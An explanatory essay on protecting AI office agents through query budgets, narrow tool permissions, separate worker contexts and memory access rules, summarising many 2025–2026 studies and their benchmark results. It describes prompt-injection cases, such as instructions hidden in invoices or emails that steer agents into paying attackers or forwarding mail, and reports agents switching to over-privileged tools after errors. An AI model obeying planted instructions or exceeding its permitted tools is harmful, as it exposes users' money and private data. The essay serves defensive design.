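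The program sets total exposure equal to that of the most exposed file. This makes sense if the worry is that someone will identify a particular file, but it can miss a secret spread across several files. The two cards, for example, would each be comfortably within budget. Another protection may help more here: the system gives every file a new random name in each session, which makes it harder for the cloud model to connect information from different sessions. In a separate test on some of their histories, Yang and colleagues similarly found that removing shared names and other connecting clues could stop a model from stating the secret, even though every individual fact was still visible.

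The firm also has to decide whom a budget applies to. If each person may learn 23 silo locations, 22 people can pool their answers and learn all 500. The trial judge in the Army case had the same trick in mind, and it is easier online, where one person can open 22 accounts. The firm could treat all outsiders as a single person and stop after disclosing 23 locations in total. That prevents pooling, but early questioners then use up everyone else's share, and a competitor could exhaust the budget on purpose.

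*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tracked when protected facts first leaked in 970 runs of up to 20 turns. Of 311 first-time leaks, 188 came between the first and third turns, and 69 came in the last ten. The study found no evidence of a steady build-up. It counted only protected facts that leaked outright, so it doesn't rule out harmless facts adding up to a secret. But a budget that allows three unrestricted questions would have acted too late to stop most of those leaks.

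### A record of what has leaked

To judge how much each release reveals, the office's agents need to know what outsiders have already learned from the other agents. They could check this in a shared record of releases, and the pooled histories in Patil and colleagues' consensus defense are a simple version of one. The contracts agent could then see that someone had already heard about the Tuesdays and the July deliveries, and give the cleaning company a vaguer answer.

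But the record puts all the pieces in one place. An American judge recognized this danger in ruling that the FBI may sometimes withhold the search slips and notes it makes while handling records requests, because a clever requester could use them to complete a mosaic (FOIA Advisor, 2017). Leaving the answers out of the record wouldn't make it safe, since even the index of a document collection can reveal which documents exist, according to *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents.

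A thief who steals the record gets only facts that some outsider already had, which is less than the payroll or the mailbox would yield. The greater danger is that the secrets themselves have to be stored alongside it, because the checker needs them to judge whether an answer would complete one. Patil and colleagues, for example, gave their agents a list of the combinations to protect. In the office, that list would include a line about the move, so an attacker who found it could learn the secret without collecting the pieces.

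The firm can reduce the risk by keeping the record and the list away from every agent that reads outside text. An ordinary program could hold both and tell the agents only whether they may answer. Instructions hidden in an email can't change what such a program does, but the program will catch only the combinations that someone thought to list. A language model might detect others, but an attacker might be able to trick it into revealing the list.

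Even a refusal without an explanation can reveal information. If the agents answer every question about deliveries except the ones about July, the courier learns that something is happening in July. To avoid that, the firm would have to refuse all questions about future deliveries, even in years when it has no plans to move.

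## How can an agent's tools be limited to what a task needs?

A query budget limits what outsiders learn from an agent's answers. Tool permissions apply earlier, by limiting what the agent can open or change.

Suppose the twenty-person firm gives its office agent a payment tool. The office manager then asks the agent to pay the cleaning company's latest invoice, which came by email and is for $480. The agent has to find the invoice, compare the price with the contract and make one payment. It doesn't need the payroll, the calendar or the web. An attacker who hides an instruction in the invoice can exploit any extra permissions, but an agent with too few can't pay the invoice. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls these two failures excessive and insufficient agency.

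### Five places to set a limit

A firm can narrow a tool permission at five points. For the cleaning invoice, the limits might look like this.

| Where the limit applies | Setting for the cleaning invoice |
|---|---|
| Which tools the model can see | Mail search, contract lookup and payment |
| Whether this step may call a tool | Payment only after the contract check |
| Which arguments the call may contain | $480, to the cleaning company's account |
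| How much of the result returns to the model | The invoice and the agreed price |
| What a sub-agent inherits | Permission to read one attachment |

Hiding tools is the bluntest of these limits. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, a 2026 paper on which tools to show an agent, points out that a planted instruction or a single mistake can trigger a dangerous tool if the agent can see it. The paper's design also hides tools the task needs until trusted evidence authorizes their use. For example, a payment tool might appear only after an ordinary program has matched the invoice to the contract.

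Giving an agent a tool does not mean approving every use of it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the system should authorize each action separately. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of common agent frameworks, found that the frameworks let developers choose an agent's tools but by default don't check whether each call is authorized.

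For a payment, the most important limits are on the arguments, such as the amount and the recipient. OAuth is the standard that lets people connect an app to their accounts without handing over a password. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues observe in *PAuth* that OAuth grants an operation such as "transfer" as a whole, even when the user only wanted to transfer $100 to Bob. A limit on arguments has to come from a source that the attacker can't edit. If the program copies the permitted account number from the email, a forged invoice will pass the check, so it is safer to use the bookkeeper's own list of suppliers.

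The payment tool only has to report whether the payment went through. If it also returns the balance and the last fifty transactions, all of that enters the context, where a later step could leak it. (Recalled memories need a similar limit.)

*Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, limits the permissions available for the whole task before the agent has read any files or tool results. Sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit, and the main agent proposes which ones each sub-agent gets in the same call that assigns its work. A hijacked main agent could therefore give a sub-agent more permissions than its work needs, but none beyond the task's limit.

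### Who writes the rules

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can't list an agent's permissions in advance, as they can for a phone app, because the permissions it needs depend on the user's request. If a user types "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent should be able to write in one comment box and do nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change, but the context may already contain a stranger's text. Starting again with an empty context is safer but loses the earlier work.

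In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules for an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may take, and an ordinary program blocks any call that no rule allows. The model drafts the first set of rules from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as results come in. A solver, which can compare two sets of rules exactly, checks whether each change would allow any call that the current rules block. Someone has to approve any change that would, and the rest take effect automatically.

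In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding those tools, and the solver flags the expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient, a change that needs no approval. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if that email leads the model to propose a rule for sending mail, the proposal is another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

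Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kim and colleagues also used, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful as before.

In those tests, the researchers had the system automatically approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore stopped nothing, and the improvement came from the rules the model wrote. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so the reviewer had little to read. But a busy office manager may read less carefully than someone taking part in an experiment.

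In the cleaning invoice example, the rules can't name an account until the agent has read the invoice, so the reviewer would see the same kind of request whether the account number was real or forged. The solver can show that the agent is requesting a new permission, but the reviewer would need the bookkeeper's list to tell whether the account is right.

The 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* reviews Progent and objects that it checks only tool calls. Progent would therefore miss an attack that changes what the agent tells its user, such as the invoice fraud that Barracuda described.

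Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of one coordinator and six specialized agents, much like the divided office. Without Progent, the team was slightly harder to attack than a single agent but slightly worse at its tasks. Adding Progent, with one set of rules for the whole team, stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, avoid having a model write the rules. Online services already sort their operations into OAuth "scopes", such as permission to read a calendar or to change it, and publish which operations each scope allows. The agent submits a plan, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in it:

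minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ, with at least one suitable scope chosen for every call.

Here *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver chooses scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and the cost is the number of operations the scope allows. Suppose one scope covers reading mail and allows 12 operations, another covers sending it and allows 3, and a third gives full access and allows 79. For a plan that reads and sends mail, the solver picks the first two, which together allow 15 operations. The user can then grant these permissions once, for the session, or always, or refuse them. The agent never holds the user's real credentials.

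The solver is useful because language models are poor at choosing the smallest set of scopes for a task. Commercial models found it 70% to 83% of the time, and open models 20% to 34%. Companies make similar mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their features required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested access to 50 operations when it needed only 32. It could have changed or deleted mail, although its interface offered only reading.

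MiniScope adds only 1% to 6% to an agent's running time, but its evaluation didn't measure how many attacks it stops. It also can't prevent misuse within a scope. If the office manager approves a scope for payments, the agent can pay anyone.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply whatever an individual user or agent would prefer. Someone labels every agent, tool and database in advance and writes rules about which sequences of calls to allow, block or refer to the user. None of the attacks in the paper's benchmarks succeeded, and agents finished about as many tasks as they did without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each app, lowered task success by up to 34% and raised false alarms in up to 20% of tasks that needed several tools. But a firm would have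 to write labels and rules for its own tools, and might not write them as well as the researchers did.

In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock has a person write one template for each kind of task. The bookkeeper could write one for supplier invoices, and each new invoice would fill in the supplier and the amount. This is probably the best option for routine work, since a firm has far fewer kinds of task than individual tasks. Templates don't help with requests that nobody foresaw, which are often the reason for having an agent.

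### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Even with sensible permissions, an agent usually has a choice of tools. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called ToolPrivBench to test how agents choose. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can all do the job, but three have more power than the job needs. For instance, to change an employee's manager, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system or write directly to the database and bypass its checks. The weaker tools return a temporary error the first time the agent calls them.

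Six of the 11 agents used an over-privileged tool before trying all the weaker ones in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Agents did this more often after errors. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two. If the supplier-payment tool timed out, an agent like this might switch to one that can send any amount to anyone.

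In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (October 2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a note to each tool's description with its type of privilege (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the agents to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after an error. The table shows results for two of the larger models. "Too early" means before the agent had tried every weaker tool.

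| Model | Added to the prompt | Powerful tool too early | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Privilege notes | 2.4% | 9.7% | 52.4% |
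| GPT-5.2 | Instruction | 1.5% | 4.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Both | 0.0% | 2.4% | 65.8% |

The notes alone mostly changed the order in which Qwen3.5 tried its tools. It tried the weaker ones, got an error from each, and then turned to a powerful one, even though retrying any of the weaker ones would have worked. The instruction made it more likely to retry. Control notes about the tools' response times didn't reduce over-privileged choices on any model, so the content of the privilege notes mattered.

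Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used a powerful tool but finished only 19.9% of the scenarios with nothing added, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported them. That may well be the right thing to do in an office. The rates depend heavily on the set-up: Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in this one. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. Notes and instructions take almost no effort to add, but removing the powerful tools is more reliable when the firm knows the task doesn't need them.

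### When there is no smallest permission

Sometimes a permission is too broad for the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent connected to GitHub, which stores code in repositories. One common type of access token gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in every repository its user can open. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs just two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository got an agent to publish its user's private ones. GitHub also offers a token that can only read a single repository, which would have prevented this, but the agent couldn't use that token to fix code if the user asked for that next.

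A task may have no single smallest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compares permissions by the operations they allow. Permission F is smaller than permission G only when G allows everything F allows and something more. Two permissions can therefore both be enough for a task, with no smaller one available that is also enough, while each allows something the other doesn't.

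Xu checked the permission tables for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, and for Google's services. Xu found no unique smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of Microsoft tasks, depending on the type of access, and for 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the problem may be more or less common for real agents.

For example, an agent may need to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service. Either of two permissions would be enough. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data, while the other allows 565 operations in 27 services but is read-only. The read-only permission is better if the firm fears sabotage, but the other may be better if the firm mainly wants to keep the agent out of its other services. A rule that picks the permission with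 the fewest operations, as MiniScope's does, would select the one that can change data.

ToolPrivBench avoids this difficulty because its reviewers removed scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege. Xu also gave six leading models a mix of minimal and larger permissions to choose from. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% another option was as good or better on all four of Xu's risk measures, which include the number of write operations and the number of services reached. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. That is sensible for someone writing a template, but an office manager who wants an invoice paid is unlikely to study them.

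### Permissions that last for minutes

A program can issue an agent's permissions for a single task and cancel them when the task ends, whereas no agency could readmit an analyst to a compartment for every document she opens. Silverlock gives the example of permission to read three database tables for the next ten minutes, and contrasts it with staff permissions, which a firm might review every quarter. Microsoft advises firms to give each agent a permanent identity with very few permissions and to add others only while a task requires them.

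Permissions can also expire within a task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the benefit by counting, at each step, the permissions that the agent holds but doesn't need for that step. The count for the invoice would be as follows.

| Policy | Read invoice | Check contract | Pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant all three for the whole task | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Add each when the agent first needs it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
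| Cancel each after its step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, the average totals were 26 for the first policy, 13 for the second and 0 for the third. The average was about 117 for an agent with every permission in its area of work. In a separate test, a small model sent an approved email and then received a delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. It sent the second email in all nine runs where its permission to send was still active, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed its proper task in every run. The test used only one workflow, and the researchers had specified exactly which permission each step needed. A real system would have to work that out.

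Expiry doesn't remove anything from the context. If the cleaning invoice contains a planted instruction, the agent reads it in the first step and still has it in the third, when the payment tool becomes available. Limiting the arguments, unlike expiry, would stop a payment to the attacker's account.

Silverlock proposes removing an agent's permissions based on what it reads. In his example, a nightly agent compares a report from a payment processor with the firm's ledgers and may also contact the processor's support desk. When the agent requests the report, the system cuts off its access to the support desk before the model sees the contents. The agent then follows a note planted in a ledger and tries to attach the full account history to a support case, but the system blocks it. Lost permissions return only in a new task. The rule resembles Brewer and Nash's wall, in which opening one company's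 files blocks access to another's. Silverlock describes the design but reports no test results.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would also charge agents for access. They take the idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. The report proposed giving intelligence staff a budget of tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on a screen for a day. In the version for agents, permission to read might cost 1 per minute, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also depends on how many of three risky things the session has involved: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. The system multiplies the price by 1 / (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the three involved, so one raises the price by half and two triple it. The system forbids sessions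 that involve all three.

That last rule would stop the office agent from paying the invoice, because the email is untrusted text, the contract is arguably sensitive data, and a payment changes something outside. The manager would have to tell the agent to pay the cleaning company $480 in a new session, where it has read neither document. This is safe, but it leaves her little reason to use an agent for invoices. Parkinson and his coauthors haven't tested the scheme, and they acknowledge that nothing naturally leads a model to save its budget.

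### How narrow permissions widen again

Narrow permissions produce more requests for approval, and people who get many requests stop reading them. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but people stop checking because most requests are legitimate. An office manager who answers 40 requests a day for 250 working days would answer 10,000 a year, and perhaps one of them would come from an attacker.

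Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests with different kinds of user, who had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests. Asking about groups of operations instead of each one cut the number of confirmations to a quarter for one simulated user, but each approval then covered more operations. The least cautious user always chose "always allow", so they had to confirm only the first few requests, and after that the agent held every permission it had asked for.

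Silverlock compares the problem to the Windows feature that asked people to confirm so many actions that they clicked without reading. He would save human approval for new templates and a few high-risk actions, and automatically refuse everything else outside the template. People would then see few enough requests to read them, but some legitimate tasks would fail until someone changed the template.

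Exceptions gradually widen an agent's permissions. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent read access to find problems, later wants it to fix them too, and grants broader access than the fixes require. Other teams grant administrator access to get a trial working and never revoke it, and temporary access without an end date becomes permanent. Government agencies are similarly slow to revoke unused authority to classify information.

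Logs can help a firm reverse this. Silverlock proposes a regular review that suggests removing any permission that has gone unused across many successful tasks, and adding any that legitimate work keeps failing without. A person decides whether to accept each suggestion, and changes apply only to future tasks. The reviewer needs judgment, because an unused permission may be there for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

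Some standing exceptions are reasonable. The bookkeeper could let the agent pay the cleaning company up to $500 a month, to the account on her list, without asking anyone. A forged invoice could then trigger a payment early, but the money would still go to the cleaners. If she instead chooses "always allow" for the payment tool, a forged invoice could get the agent to send any amount to any account.

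## How should an agent's context and memory be divided?

Tool permissions limit what an agent can open, but not what stays in its context afterward or what it saves to memory. A firm can limit both by having short-lived worker agents read documents in separate contexts, and by controlling which memories the system loads into each conversation.

### Short-lived workers

*AgentSys* found that a planted instruction was more likely to succeed the earlier an undefended agent read it. In AgentDojo benchmark tasks with four tool calls, the attack succeeded 60.5% of the time when the instruction arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and never with the fourth. The last figure is nearly guaranteed, because an agent that stops right after reading an instruction has no chance to follow it. The others fit the idea that an instruction does more harm the more decisions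 it can affect.

The paper's remedy is to keep raw tool results out of the main agent's context. Before each tool call, the main agent lists the fields to return and their types. For the cleaning company's email, it might request the price as a number, whether the contract renews automatically as true or false, and the notice deadline as text. A new worker then receives the email, the list of fields and a short record of the calls so far, but not the user's request or the main agent's history. The worker returns the completed fields, and the system discards its context. Because the main agent chooses the fields before any model reads the email, nothing in the email can cause it to request more.

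A worker sometimes needs tools, for example to open an attachment. It can read without approval, but a second model must approve any call with an outside effect, such as sending mail. The second model sees the user's request and the record of calls, but none of the text the tools returned. If it rejects a call, another model deletes anything in the email that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

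| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Separate workers only | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Approval and deletion only | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Everything | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Using separate workers alone stopped most attacks but made the agent worse at its job, and the other two steps made up the loss. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the gains may be smaller with models that are harder to fool.

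Text fields are the main weakness. A worker that has to return a supplier's name can return the name followed by an instruction. The program that receives the result checks only that the data is well-formed, so a manipulated worker could also add a field that nobody requested. When an automated attacker refined its text over repeated attempts, its success rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% on banking tasks. A stricter program could reject extra fields and, wherever possible, accept only numbers, true-or-false answers and choices from a fixed list, but it would still accept a false price.

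The worker also reports only what the main agent asked for. If the email mentions that the cleaners are closing in March, the worker has no field for reporting it. But the main agent can still make the useful remark about the manager's leave, because it gets the deadline and can compare it with the calendar. The design keeps the stranger's wording away from the main agent while passing on the facts it requested.

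AgentSandbox, the design by Zhang and colleagues, restricts information going the other way, from the agent that holds the user's profile to the worker that deals with outsiders. The system revises its rules for what the worker may receive based on how tasks turn out, balancing success against the private data released. If a release looks unjustified, the agent can ask the user for a reason.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the defense reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 49.3% to 5.6% on banking tasks, from 74.3% to 3.8% on Slack tasks, from 27.1% to 7.1% on travel tasks and from 26.7% to 0.8% on office tasks. Without attacks, the agent completed an average of 82.0% of tasks with the defense and 83.8% without it. Completion fell more on the office tasks, from 77.5% to 70.0%, and these are the closest to the twenty-person firm's work.

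The firm would want no single agent to both read the cleaning company's email and have access to the payroll.

### Where to keep memories

A worker's context disappears when its task ends, but memory is supposed to last. The simplest arrangement is to keep all memories in one store. As Liu (2026) notes in *Authorization Before Context*, OpenClaw and similar self-hosted agents work this way. Each keeps a list of people who may talk to it, but all of those conversations draw on the same memories.

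The usual alternative is to split the store by user, session or project. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, systems with several agents generally either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which prevents agents from learning from one another. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) splits memory by project. A workspace keeps the task description, settings and finished work, but no transcripts, reasoning or tool logs. A colleague who takes over the contract renewals would get the checklist without the conversation in which someone mentioned a salary.

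Splitting can also make a memory ambiguous. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) gives the example of a profile that names Troy, refers to him as "he" for several entries, and then mentions his girlfriend. If the system stores that last entry separately from the earlier ones, a model can't determine whose girlfriend she is.

A third arrangement keeps all memories in one store and attaches an access rule to each. An early example is Collaborative Memory (2025), which *AIM* (2026) describes as a network of links between users and agents that defines who may use what, with private and shared tiers of memory. Somebody has to write those permissions and keep them correct. Liu's system instead derives permissions from who took part in each conversation.

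### The audience rule

In Liu's system, each memory carries its audience, which is the set of people (or other agents) who were present when the agent recorded it. Before each call to the model, a program compares that audience with the people in the current conversation. If V is the set of current viewers and A is the memory's audience, the program admits the memory only if

V ⊆ A.

The agent can use a memory only if everyone now present took part in the conversation it came from. Suppose the office agent belongs to the firm's owner, who takes part in all its conversations. The table shows which memories it could use in a private chat and in larger ones.

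| Memory | Original audience | Owner alone | Owner and bookkeeper | Owner, bookkeeper and driver | Unclear who is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm may move | Owner | Yes | No | No | No |
| The driver's raise | Owner, bookkeeper | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Early closing on Friday | Owner, bookkeeper, driver | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opening hours | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the program can't determine who is present, it treats the conversation as public and admits only public memories. Private memories stay private. If it can't determine who was present when the agent learned something, it doesn't save that information.

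A smaller group can always use at least as many memories as a larger group that includes it. So the bookkeeper can ask the agent privately about the early closing she heard about in the group chat. If memory were split by conversation, the agent couldn't recall the group chat when she asked.

The rule can be annoyingly strict. If a new employee joins the group chat, the agent can no longer use the memory about Friday in that chat, even though everyone else already knows. If the owner told the bookkeeper and the driver about the closing in separate chats, the agent has two memories with different audiences and can use neither when the owner talks to both of them together. Liu accepts this because merging the audiences would require judging whether two statements mean the same thing, and a mistake could leak a secret. A follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), lets the owner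 explicitly share one memory with a named group.

Liu tested the rule on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry and conversations with contradictory evidence about who was present. No forbidden fact entered the context. As Liu says, the design guarantees this result, because a program drops every memory that fails the test before the model sees anything. The result shows that the software follows the rule, not that attackers tried hard and failed. The comparison's outcome was also guaranteed, because the version without the rule was designed to include the forbidden facts.

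The follow-up is more informative because it also measured whether the agent could still find what it was allowed to use. Liu generated 10,000 artificial histories of conversations among several people and retrieved five memories for each question.

| Storage | Relevant, permitted memories found | Contexts with a forbidden memory |
|---|---|---|
| One global store | 67.4% | 82% |
| Separate store for each session | 74.0% | 0% |
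| One store with the audience rule | 97.2% | 0% |

The global store did worst on both counts because memories about other people took up some of the five places. On one type of question, it found 97.4% when there were no competing memories and 61.6% when there were eight. On conversations written by other researchers, all the arrangements found about the same amount. The rule therefore seems to have little downside, but how much it improves retrieval depends on how many competing memories there are.

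However, the audience rule ignores the task. In the owner's private chat, it lets the agent see every memory, even if she has only asked about an invoice. If the agent reads a stranger's email in that context, an instruction hidden in the email can get the agent to use any of those memories. The rule keeps the driver from learning about the move, but the firm still needs a separate worker to read the email.

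### Letting the model decide

A simpler approach is to put all the memories in the context and trust the model to use them discreetly. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten fictional people. Each had about 147 facts, on subjects such as health, money and legal trouble, and about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or writing to a landlord. GPT-5 answered as three people with different attitudes to privacy, labeling which facts each task needed and which didn't belong. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. Each model being tested then wrote the message for each task five times, with all the person's facts in its context.

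| Model | Facts disclosed at least once where they didn't belong | Needed facts included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

The models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. One letter to a landlord negotiating a lease mentioned a suspended nursing license, and a message to a benefits office included a divorce case number.

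The middle column counts a fact as soon as it leaks in any message. That suits someone with a secret, who cares whether it ever gets out, but it is a poor measure of how bad a typical message is. Small risks add up over many messages, just as they do when many people know a source's name. GPT-5 had inappropriately disclosed only 0.1% of the facts after one task, but 9.6% after 40, and 25.1% when it wrote each message five times.

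GPT-5 leaked less when told to be careful, but it also left out more of what the recipient needed. In a test on one Qwen model, letting the model reason before it answered worked better, with little loss of useful content. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the same benchmark to show that further training can make leaks worse, because a model trained to be more helpful may volunteer private memories where they don't belong.

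*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* reports that many labels in the benchmark's released data are empty, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The models tested are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, Fu, Qin and colleagues, in *CI-Work*, found similar violations in simulated office work, at rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

The audience rule wouldn't solve this problem. If the owner asks in a private chat for a letter to her landlord, the rule admits every memory. If the program counts the landlord as a viewer, the rule excludes all the owner's private facts, including the income the landlord needs to see. A filter that selects facts by task, like AgentSandbox's, suits letters better, although it also depends on a model's judgment. For routine letters, the firm could list the facts each kind requires.

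### When a summary loses its source

Access rules on memories work only if the system knows where each memory came from, and summaries tend to lose that information. Suppose the office agent summarizes the week from the group chat and from the owner's chat with the bookkeeper. Liu would have the agent write a separate summary for each audience if possible. If it has to write a single summary, only people in both audiences may see it, in this case the owner and the bookkeeper. If the system can't trace all of a summary's sources, it doesn't use the summary.

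In eight test cases, limiting each mixed item to the people its sources had in common kept all eight items available, while banning mixed items made all eight unavailable. But twenty conversations may have nobody in common except the owner, so only the owner could see a summary of them. Liu's first system also withheld its running summaries of people and companies from everyone but the owner, because they didn't record where each statement came from.

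A summary can also omit who said something. If the cleaning company writes that the new price is $560, the agent might save "the price is $560" and later treat it as something the owner had agreed to. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven ways of writing memories with seven models. They compared pairs of histories containing the same claim, which came from the user in one history and only from another source in the other. In 48 of the 49 combinations of method and model, the system at least sometimes saved the claim from the other source as if it had more authority than that source did. The remaining combination avoided the mistake only by saving none of those claims. The average rate of the mistake was 17.8%.

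When the researchers required a model to save the claim, the error rate fell from 55.8% to 9.9% if they also asked it to record who said it and whether the user had agreed. In a test of the whole process, the system stored each memory with a label specifying what its source could authorize. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the agent completed about 40% of its legitimate tasks with or without the labels. That share is low partly because the total includes every task for which the system had failed to save or retrieve the necessary memory.

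Compaction, the summarizing of a nearly full context, causes the same confusion within a single session. Systems such as Progent work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the software put the summary where such a system looks for the user's latest message. The summary can contain text from any document the agent has read, so the system could grant permissions based on a supplier's words as if the user had written them.

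In one test, the user had named the account to pay, but a document gave a different one. When a model wrote the permissions from a summary, they allowed payment to the document's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a stronger model wrote them. Permissions written from the user's own words never allowed this. Better summaries can't fully fix the problem, because a forged invoice that looks exactly like a real one will be summarized the same way.

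The paper's solution is to give the agent the summary and the permission system only the user's messages. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each of these messages when it arrives and keeps the message unchanged through compaction. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the system grants no permissions. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked runs in which the agent worked from the summary. In October 2026 OpenAI made a similar change to the program that reviews Codex's actions, which now attributes summaries to the assistant. Neither fix helps if the user says only "pay whatever account is on the invoice", but the bookkeeper's list of suppliers would.

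Attackers exploit the same weakness with poisoned memories, which they plant for the agent to recall later. Under the audience rule, a planted memory keeps the audience of the conversation it came from, so the cleaning company can't use one to open the owner's private discussions to suppliers. But the owner belongs to every audience, so the planted note can still turn up in her private chat, where the agent has the most access. The agent would need a label like Zhan and colleagues' to read the note without treating it as her instruction.

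### Forgetting on purpose

An agent starts each new session with only the information about the firm that the system loads, whereas an analyst who leaves a compartment still remembers what she read there. If the office agent answers a question about overtime on Monday and the system then erases the payslip, an attacker who hijacks the agent on Tuesday won't find the payslip in its context or memory. The firm can also set memories to expire, so nobody has to remember to delete them.

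The firm often loses little by doing this, because the salaries are still in the payroll records and the agent can look them up again when someone with permission asks. It makes more sense to save how to do a task than copies of the records it used. Other memories, such as the owner's reasons for choosing a supplier, are harder to replace, and deleting them is a real loss. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of agents that share memory among several people, tested usefulness, access control and forgetting at 2,218 points in 91 long histories and found a consistent tension among the three.

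Deletion has to extend to memories derived from the original, because they can contain the same information. If the agent wrote "the driver earns less than the others" in a weekly summary, erasing the payslip leaves most of the secret in the summary. Liu cites a 2026 study by Lei Chen and colleagues that found traces of deleted data in memories derived from it. In Liu's follow-up design, deleting a memory also disables every memory derived from it, starting with the next call to the model. Liu didn't test this, and the design doesn't cover erasing the data from the disk.

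The firm would also have to erase the embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a memory system uses to search for text by meaning. Someone who stole an embedding could guess the salary behind it by running the same software on every plausible figure and seeing which result came closest. Logs are a bigger problem, because a log that records the full context of each call contains every payslip the agent has opened. The firm would have to erase these too, along with backups, a worker's saved notes and any copies held by the company that runs the model. Erasing the agent's memory does little if the agent can still open the payroll at any time.

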